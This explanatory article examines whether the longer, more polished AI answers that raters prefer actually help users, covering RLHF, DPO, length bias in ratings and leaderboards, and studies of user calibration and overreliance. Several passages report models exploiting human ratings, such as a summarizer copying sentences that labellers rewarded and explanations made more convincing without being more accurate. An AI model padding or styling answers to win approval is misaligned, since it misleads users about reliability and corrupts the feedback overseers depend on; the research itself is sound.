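# Whether the longer AI answers people prefer help them more

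## How ratings train AI assistants, and how usefulness is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, which their developers have trained further to answer requests. In much of that further training, people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. People often choose the longer answer, or the one with more polish (fluency, structure and formatting that can change while the substance stays the same). A rating alone cannot show whether those answers also help users be more accurate, decide better, work faster or learn more.

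Suppose a cook has a cake recipe for a 9-inch round pan, owns only an 8-inch square one, and asks an assistant what to change. The assistant could answer correctly in about 60 words: "Use the recipe unchanged. A 9-inch round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and an 8-inch square pan has the same, so the batter will sit at the same depth and need about the same time in the oven. Start checking five minutes early, because the corners of a square pan brown before the middle sets." It could also answer correctly in 300 words, giving the same advice under a bold heading, then adding the formula for the area of a circle, a table of common pans, a paragraph on depth and baking time and, near the end, a note to lower the oven by 25 °F if the pan is glass.

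A rater comparing the two answers isn't in the middle of baking, doesn't know whether the cook's pan is metal or glass, and will never find out how the cake turned out. He sees that the long answer contains everything in the short one plus a table, and he may well mark it as more helpful. At roughly 240 words a minute, the cook needs fifteen seconds to read the short answer and seventy-five to read the long one. If her pan is metal, she does the same thing after reading either answer, and the short one saves her a minute. If it is glass, the long answer is better, provided she reads as far as the note.

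### From a vote to a training signal

The rater's vote is a stated preference, or rating, meaning any judgment a person gives of an answer, by scoring it or choosing between two, before its effect on the task is known. Ratings differ from survey priorities, which are the things people say they want from an AI in general. The same rater might tell a pollster that he likes brevity. Some researchers use "stated" only for survey replies and call votes between answers "revealed" preferences, which makes a vote sound like evidence of which answer worked, although the rater is still predicting which one will.

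*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a typical set-up in which a user sees two responses and picks the more helpful and honest one. The paper's definition of helpfulness includes doing the task "as concisely and efficiently as possible", but whether a choice reflects that criterion depends on the user.

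To train on such votes, a developer first has to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

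The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an answer that leads by one point, and 88% for one that leads by two. Each answer gets a single score, so a vote for an answer because its arithmetic is correct counts the same as a vote for an answer because it has an attractive table.

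A reward model estimates these scores for answers that nobody has rated. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $w$ marks the answer that won the vote and $l$ the one that lost. This loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the loser scores higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request, and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Other people had written the requests, and the paper acknowledges that a contractor could misjudge what the user had wanted.

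In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a copy of that model from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

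Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the old model, with the probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Read backwards, this gives an answer's score as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request, and that term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same request. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that involves the language model alone:

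$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

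In both RLHF and DPO, the votes are a proxy, a quantity that developers measure or optimize in place of the one that matters. Heavy optimization can make the two diverge. Early on, the proxy worked fairly well. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, the rate of made-up facts fell from 41% to 21%. But Ouyang and colleagues also listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among the remaining faults.

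An earlier experiment shows more clearly how ratings can mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 human comparisons to train the language model GPT-2 to summarize articles. Labellers preferred its summaries even to human-written ones. But the model mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. They warned that high ratings from the same pool of labellers show that the model fits those labellers' ratings, but not whether the ratings capture what anyone cares about.

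### The four outcomes

An outcome is what happens to the user's task: correct answers, quality of a decision, material learned, or time taken. For the cook, accuracy is whether she concludes that the batter will fit. Decision quality is whether she turns the oven down if she uses a glass pan. Learning is whether she can handle a 10-inch round pan next month without the assistant. Time is how many seconds pass before the cake goes in. Improving one outcome can worsen another, since reading the formula for a circle takes time today and helps her later only if she remembers it.

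Accuracy and time are the easiest to measure. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built an interface called Planorama in which 126 people answered 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama-3 405B. The researchers recorded whether each person's first answer was right and how long they took, up to a limit of 180 seconds. Their main score counted time only for correct answers, because reaching a wrong answer quickly doesn't save the person time.

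Raw averages would still mislead, since a skilled user can succeed with a poor plan. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each person's skill and the difficulty of each question-and-plan pair. The chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. When two pairs share a question, any difference in difficulty comes from the plans, so the pair with the lower difficulty has the better plan.

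Decision quality is harder to measure, because a sensible choice can turn out badly. Researchers usually compare the choice with one that experts have agreed on, or set a task whose best option they already know. To measure learning, they take the answer away before testing people, since a quiz with the answer still on the screen measures reading. Preferably, they give the test some days later and compare the results with an earlier test.

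### Calibration and overreliance

An answer also changes how sure people are. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right; Askell and colleagues give the example of an AI that is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. The same test applies to a person judging an AI's answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people for the probability that a model's answer was correct, sorted the replies into bins $B_m$ by confidence, and computed the expected calibration error:

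$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

For each bin, this measure takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then weights it by the bin's share of all $N$ replies. Someone who is 90% confident in each of ten answers, and gets six right, has an error of 0.30.

Calibration alone is a weak test. If a model is right 55% of the time, a person who answers "55%" every time is perfectly calibrated, even if they can't tell which answers are right. So Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who guesses would score 0.5.

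Overreliance is accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. In the multiple-choice part of the same study, which used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, participants gave the model's answer as their own in 82% of responses, though the models were right only about half the time. Based on the reported figures, roughly four in ten responses repeated a wrong answer. This was less harmful than it sounds, because the questions were hard for people without expertise, and when participants overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Overreliance also has to be measured alongside accuracy, because a person who rejects every AI answer scores zero on overreliance however often they are wrong.

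### What three study designs can show about length

In a random-length study, researchers give people longer and shorter answers to the same questions, assigned at random or on a balanced schedule. A difference in results then comes from the version people read rather than from the reader or the question. Steyvers and colleagues did this in their second set of experiments, with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version of about nine words gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

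The explanations differed in content as well as length, though. The researchers got short ones by telling the model to use as few words as possible, so the long ones also contained more reasons, and the nine-word version contained none. Such a study shows the combined effect of length and the content that models add with it. The researchers have to test separately whether people preferred the version that helped them more.

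A paired study collects ratings and outcomes on the same answers. In Planorama, users saw two plans for a question, voted for the one they expected to help more, and then worked with one that the software chose at random, so their preferences didn't affect which plan was tested. From 5,584 votes and 4,388 attempts, Balepur and colleagues could compute agreement rates. An agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins on two measures, and 50% is the rate expected by chance.

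This study directly tests whether ratings track usefulness, but it cannot isolate the effect of length. The researchers asked the models for plans that differed in strategy, specificity and number of steps, so any of these might explain why one plan worked better than another. Users in Planorama also tended to vote for the shorter plan, so a preference for longer plans cannot explain any gap the study found between votes and success.

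An assistance study compares people who have an AI answer with people who have none, or who have only a search engine. Balepur and colleagues also made this comparison and found that users were more accurate with a plan than without one. Such results are important evidence on whether AI helps at all, but they are easy to misread as support for long answers. A 300-word answer may help more than no answer but less than a 60-word one, and an assistance study doesn't compare the two lengths.

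### Extra text, and the shortest answer that suffices

There are good reasons to expect extra text to help. It can supply context that the user did not know to ask for, such as the note on glass pans. It can also let the user check the answer. A cook who sees both areas can redo the calculation instead of having to trust the advice to "use the recipe unchanged". Extra text can also correct a false premise. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to redirect ill-informed requests, such as how to build a website in assembly language (a notation close to the processor's own instructions), and redirecting takes more words than complying. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes said too much and sometimes too little, hedging at length on simple questions and leaving some false premises unchallenged.

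Longer answers also have clear drawbacks. They take more time to read, even for users who needed only the first line. A hurried reader can miss an important fact in the twentieth line. Length can also give people unwarranted confidence in an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people surer of the model's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measure excess length with a benchmark called YapBench. For each of 304 requests, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user, and counted how many characters longer a model's reply was. The requests are deliberately simple. Of these, 60 have little or no content ("42", or a row of dots), 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For example, if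 a request asks how to count the lines in a file, the minimal sufficient answer is the 14-character command `wc -l file.txt`. A reply that adds an explanation and comes to 173 characters has an excess of 159.

The researchers tested 76 models, the newest from late 2025, and averaged each model's median excess length across the three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average, at 23 characters. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 97, Gemini 2.5 Pro 540 and GLM-4.5 1,427. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added bulleted facts about Jupiter's size. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

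YapBench does not study users. It measures how far an answer exceeds a baseline length, but not how long the excess takes to read or whether it helps. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail is useful, to guard against rewarding brevity for its own sake. They set the baselines by internal review and concede that some subjectivity remains, even for simple questions. For two wordings of a question about the freezing point of water, one baseline is "0 °C" and the other is "0". Judging what is enough for their "typical user" is harder when the request is more complex than asking for a planet's name, because the answer depends on who is asking. For example, the 60 words about the cake are enough for a cook with a metal pan, but a cook with a glass pan needs another sentence.

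## What people reward when they rate answers

Several large collections of ratings come from people who asked their own questions. Researchers can use them to estimate how much length counts towards a high rating. But the collections don't record outcomes, and nobody assigned the lengths at random, so the ratings can't show whether the favoured answers helped.

### Several answers to one prompt

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that crowdworkers held with AI models in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first filled in a survey about what they wanted from an AI, then held a median of six conversations each, some on any subject they chose and others on their values or a controversial topic. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every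 answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these answers.

Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because prompts and raters differ so much. Suppose one person asks for the capital of Peru, gets four answers of about ten words, and rates them all near 90. Another asks whether his country should admit more immigrants, gets four answers of about 150 words, dislikes them all, and rates them near 50. If a researcher pools the eight ratings, short answers look better, although neither person preferred a shorter answer to a longer one. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing each answer only with the others in its conversation. They treated the rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$ as a sum of separate parts:

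$$\text{rating}_{cj}=\sum_k \beta_k x_k+\alpha_c+\mu_{\text{model}}+\pi_{\text{position}}+\text{error}$$

The term $\alpha_c$ accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation share, such as a hard question or a generous rater. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ account for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen, so the estimated effect of length isn't inflated merely because a good model tends to write long answers. The $x_k$ are twelve features of the text, and each $\beta_k$ is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature when the others stay the same. Length is measured as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120.

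| Feature of the answer | Survey item it stands in for | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off or repetitive) | well-written | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | reflects my values | +0.83 |
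| Phrases that mark other viewpoints | multiple viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | factual and informative | −0.51 |
| Cautions and caveats | safe | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, and the three features missing from the table had weights close to zero. But 5.56 points is small compared with the 52 points that typically separated a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6%, so most of what made people favour an answer is not in the table. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length was smaller, at 1.84 points, but still clearly positive.

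Counting numbers and capitalized words is a crude measure of how factual an answer is, and nobody checked the facts, so we can't conclude that people value length above facts. Participants did rate their favourite opening answer, and they tended to rate longer ones as more "factual and informative". But that item combines two qualities, and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more accurate.

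The answers were also short, with a median length of 57 words, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. So the weight on length mostly reflects choices between answers of a few sentences, and is little evidence of whether people would rather read a paragraph or a page.

### Survey priorities and requests

The PRISM survey asked participants how important it was that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on, but not how long its answers should be. Chen and colleagues call these survey priorities "stated" preferences and the ratings "revealed" ones. Some participants raised length themselves in the comments they wrote after each conversation. Text-matching rules identified requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter answers from 7%.

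Both figures are rough. An independent coder who checked a sample found that about three quarters of the flagged requests were real, but the rules appeared to have missed around four in five actual requests, often because the wording was indirect. The comments were also about answers with a median length of 57 words, and someone who wanted more from those might well prefer shorter answers from the wordier models of 2026.

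Participants who asked for shorter answers more often than longer ones in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of their requests. The link held when the researchers used only earlier conversations, so requests helped predict ratings that people had not yet given. Oddly, requests showed no detectable link with ratings in the conversation they were about, which is a reason to treat the result with caution.

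By contrast, Chen and colleagues found no detectable relation between how much participants rewarded length and how they ranked attributes in the survey. The raw importance scores showed one unexpected exception, which was that people who cared more that an AI reflect their values rewarded length less. Participants who ranked an attribute highly did tend to favour models that other people had judged strong on it. But a short answer can be as factual as a long one, so ranking "factual" highly doesn't indicate what length a person prefers.

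A smaller study found a similar mismatch when people decided whether they wanted an AI's help at all. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked in which one they would rather have an AI draft the reply. In a survey afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, yet their 750 choices were unrelated to urgency and correlated with the effort of writing the email (0.60). Lai and colleagues call this an "inversion", which is a little strong because the average ranks for urgency and effort were almost tied (2.06 and 2.18). Still, a rule that weighted the factors by survey answers predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3%.

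There is less evidence that raters prefer brevity. In PRISM, 12% of participants praised an answer for being brief, while 32% praised one for its detail. The weight participants gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven would rate longer answers lower. These participants are hard to identify because a handful of conversations gives a very noisy estimate for any one person. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two halves, the estimates from one half barely correlated with those from the other. The preference may also depend on the task, since Planorama's users leaned towards shorter plans.

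### Leaderboards that correct for length and style

PRISM's models are old, but public leaderboards collect votes on newer ones. On these sites, often called arenas, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from the July 2026 data release of Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The rankings cover 116 models. The answers had a median length of 691 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than those in PRISM.

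Arenas usually rank models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model one score. A "style-controlled" ranking, which the arena LMArena pioneered in 2024, adds the differences in presentation between the two answers:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, $\Delta_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in answer A minus the amount in answer B, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Ranking models by $\beta$ estimates how they would rank if their answers had the same measured features.

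When the calculation included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning. Between two evenly matched models, that raises the chance of a win from 50% to about 54%. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold text fell to 11.0%. For length it was 8.3%, enough to raise the chance of a win from 50% to 52%, and for varied vocabulary it was 16.8%. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, which makes it harder to estimate how much each feature contributes.

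Length also predicted wins much more strongly between shorter answers than between longer ones. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in contests between shorter answers, and 6.3% higher odds in contests between longer ones. A fixed correction for length therefore doesn't fit both kinds of contest.

Corrections can change a ranking a lot. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in late July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

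Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether corrected rankings agree better with benchmarks that don't rely on votes, and found no sign that they do. Across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after the correction for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The formatting correction slightly lowered agreement with all seven benchmarks they compared, though every difference was small enough to be chance. The models that people preferred also used more formatting on average, so a correction may remove some real quality along with the bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right, since neither shows which model will help a user more.

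Another response is to ask voters for more than one verdict. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK hold conversations of at least three turns with pairs of unnamed models, drawn from a set of 28. Participants judged task performance separately from communication style, which included tone and whether the level of detail was appropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both, but Grok 3 ranked 2nd on task performance and 8th on style. Rankings also varied with age. Magistral Medium ranked 1st among Americans under 35 and 10th among Britons aged 55 and over. Asking separately about the task makes votes easier to interpret, but they still record how people rate an answer rather than how much it helps them.

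### When the longer answer deserves to win

People can have good reason to prefer longer answers. The longer answer about the cake includes the note on glass pans, and a voter who prefers it for that reason is rewarding useful information. Some of the voting patterns fit this explanation. In Compar:IA, length counted most when answers were short, which is when an extra sentence is most likely to add something missing. In PRISM, the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Someone who writes a detailed request, or asks about a dispute with several sides, probably needs a longer reply.

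Whether an answer is too long depends on the request, so word counts can't measure it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, gives its annotators the example of a yes-or-no question, where a bare "yes" is succinct and a reply that restates the question and explains itself is verbose. Two answers of the same length can be rated at opposite ends of the scale from succinct to verbose if the requests differ.

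Experts' preferences can also track quality better than their rubric scores do. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, then asked practising lawyers to compare them in pairs and to score them against detailed rubrics. The comparisons matched the intended order in 66.9% of pairs and the rubric scores in 54.2%, and comparing took less than half as long as scoring. The researchers set the quality levels by varying the model's instructions, so a match shows that the lawyers' choice agreed with those instructions, not that the chosen document would have served a client better.

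*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to descriptions of clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but they tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a grading rubric, whether the case description was short or long. The rubric doesn't measure patient outcomes, but the lower scores show that the longer answers didn't reliably include what mattered most for safety.

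We can't tell from votes alone which of these cases a given preference resembles. Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments that vary presentation while holding content fixed, which is feasible for bold text and headings. Length is harder to isolate because cutting words usually cuts content, so experiments on length have to test whether the user missed what was cut.

### The description and the work

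One experiment scored what people produced, though it varied the description of the model rather than the length of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first saw a page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Participants then recreated a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. They rated the model before and after these tasks.

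The page clearly affected first impressions. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at an average of 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, both groups' views had become more realistic, but the gap had not fully closed.

GPT-5 graded the submissions against a rubric, and people whose models were actually stronger scored higher (a coefficient of 0.44, p < 0.001). The model's description made no detectable difference to scores (0.14, p = 0.28), though with 162 people, a small effect is still possible. The description did change how people worked, at least on the initials task, where those who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages and submitted work closer to the model's own wording.

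How well people had done also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. The standardized coefficients were −0.01 for a questionnaire on usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for perceived intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted the change much better, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. This may be partly because quality was hard to grade. GPT-5's scores correlated with human graders' scores at only 0.30 on average, and the human graders agreed with one another no better. Such noise can hide a real link, but the same scores still distinguished strong models from weak ones. Participants also had little evidence of how well they had done, because the bonus went to the best submission in the whole study and nobody could know their result when they filled in the last questionnaire.

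People gave these opinions of a model after a session of work, so they differ from votes on single answers. Arenas hide the models' names until people have voted, which removes much of the influence of reputation, although Morabito and colleagues point out that a user may recognize a model from its output. A satisfaction survey inside a branded product does not hide the name, so reputation can influence the ratings more.

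## Longer explanations: effects on confidence and on catching errors

A longer explanation might expose a mistake in an AI answer, or it might make a wrong answer look well supported. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing people explanations of different lengths for the same answers and asking how likely each answer was to be right. Their 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all released by 2024. In the first part, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read versions that differed in length and in how certain they sounded, which makes this part a random-length study.

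### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can measure its confidence in the answer it gives. If a model answering a question with options A to D puts 46% of its probability on C, more than on any other letter, it will answer C with a confidence of 46%. For trivia questions without options, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether the answer it had just given was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Users normally see an explanation of why the answer is C without any of these numbers, and may come away 95% sure that it is correct.

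The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own, measured here as a difference in calibration error. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5's default explanations, people's calibration error was 0.264, compared with 0.104 for the model's own probabilities. People scored 0.59 on discrimination and the model scored 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5.

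On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was mostly overconfidence. Some of that may be because the researchers, who wanted to cover the full range of model confidence, included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions but 63% of the complete set, so a person who expected its usual performance would look somewhat overconfident. But people were also poor at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and expecting too much of every answer wouldn't cause that. Knowing the subject didn't clearly help. For GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had a discrimination score of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

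### What the extra words added

In the random-length part, each answer came with one of nine explanations, which combined three wordings ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A."

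People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the single sentence. Steyvers and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short explanations, which means the data are 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as they are if it doesn't. The factor for short explanations against the single sentence was over 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the effect's size. Wording also had a clear effect, with factors over 100 for each step up in certainty with all three models.

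The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one. Since the answers were identical, the added confidence had no basis in accuracy. It does most harm when people are already too sure of the model's answers, as participants were with the default multiple-choice explanations, but it would bring the confidence of someone who doubts the model too much closer to the model's actual accuracy.

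This result is less general than it sounds, partly because the wording in the experiment had no connection to the model's actual confidence. Participants could read "I am sure" above a wrong answer and "I am not sure" above a right one. This probably explains why discrimination was lower at every length than the 0.59 or 0.60 that people achieved with default explanations. A long explanation might have helped more if its wording had matched the model's confidence.

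The instructions also changed what the explanations claimed. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. Its long "not sure" explanation included a confused doubt about direction but returned to the right answer. Its short "not sure" explanation stated that the carts might have different velocities and ended with a different option as the correct one, so people had good reason to trust the long version more in this case.

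Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. This habit may be sensible with people but fail with language models. Someone who can give five reasons for an answer often knows more than someone who can give only one. But once a model has an answer, it can produce five fluent reasons for it whether or not the answer is right. The researchers also suspect that training models to win people's approval makes their explanations too convincing.

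### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording were honest. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its answer, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two cut-offs. The rule for choosing an explanation was

$$s(p)=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

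For GPT-3.5, the cut-offs were 0.65 and 0.75, so if the model gave its answer a 70% probability, the matching wording was "somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues tested this rule on the responses they already had, without running a new experiment. They kept only the responses in which the participant happened to have seen the matching wording.

| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
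|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Calibration error (lower is better) and discrimination (higher is better) both improved for all three models, and people's calibration error for GPT-4o mini fell below the model's own. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same responses, which inflates the results. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the scores were still better than with default explanations, at 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations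 in a more or a less certain tone, produced similar gains.

The matching rule ignored length, so people got better at judging the answers without anyone shortening the explanations. A few accurate words about certainty were more useful for deciding whether to believe an answer than 50 or 80 extra words of reasoning.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants estimated whether the model was right and then chose an answer themselves. Matched wording improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their choices. Learning that the model has low confidence in A doesn't tell a person whether to pick B, C or D instead. Outside the experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up, so the benefit may be larger in practice, but the study didn't test this. According to a press release about the work (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers thinks developers can train AI tools to write explanations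 that help users gauge uncertainty. That is plausible, but the experiments used only prompts, not training, to make the models sound more or less sure.

### Accepting advice about a route

Confidence matters mainly because it affects what people do. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) varied the length of AI explanations in Japanese and recorded whether people accepted the route the AI recommended. In their first experiment, people were more likely to accept the advice with an explanation than without one, but 300 characters worked no better than 100. A second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted the advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000.

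Maehigashi and Yamada describe this as a threshold at about 100 characters, which they equate to roughly 50 English words. By the same conversion, the longest version was about 500 words, so a page-long explanation persuaded people no more than a paragraph did. The threshold's exact position is less certain. They report that 300 characters persuaded people more than 50 did, but they don't report this for 100, so the effect could level off anywhere between 50 and 300. A difference that isn't significant may also be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

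This fits quite well with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, whose short explanations were under 50 words and whose long ones were over 50. If acceptance and confidence both level off at around that length, the two sets of results would suggest that a few sentences of explanation persuade people more than one sentence does, but that the much longer answers of current assistants gain little further trust from their length. The match is imperfect because ratings of trust in the route study did not vary with the length of the explanation, even where acceptance did, though trusting an AI in general is different from believing a particular answer.

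This study shows that a longer explanation can change a decision, but it can't show whether the change was for the better, because the choice of route was a matter of taste.

### Catching a wrong conclusion

To test whether length affects how well people catch mistakes, researchers need answers they know are wrong. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. GPT-5 had written an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each item in August 2025, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had made the conclusion wrong without changing the reasoning.

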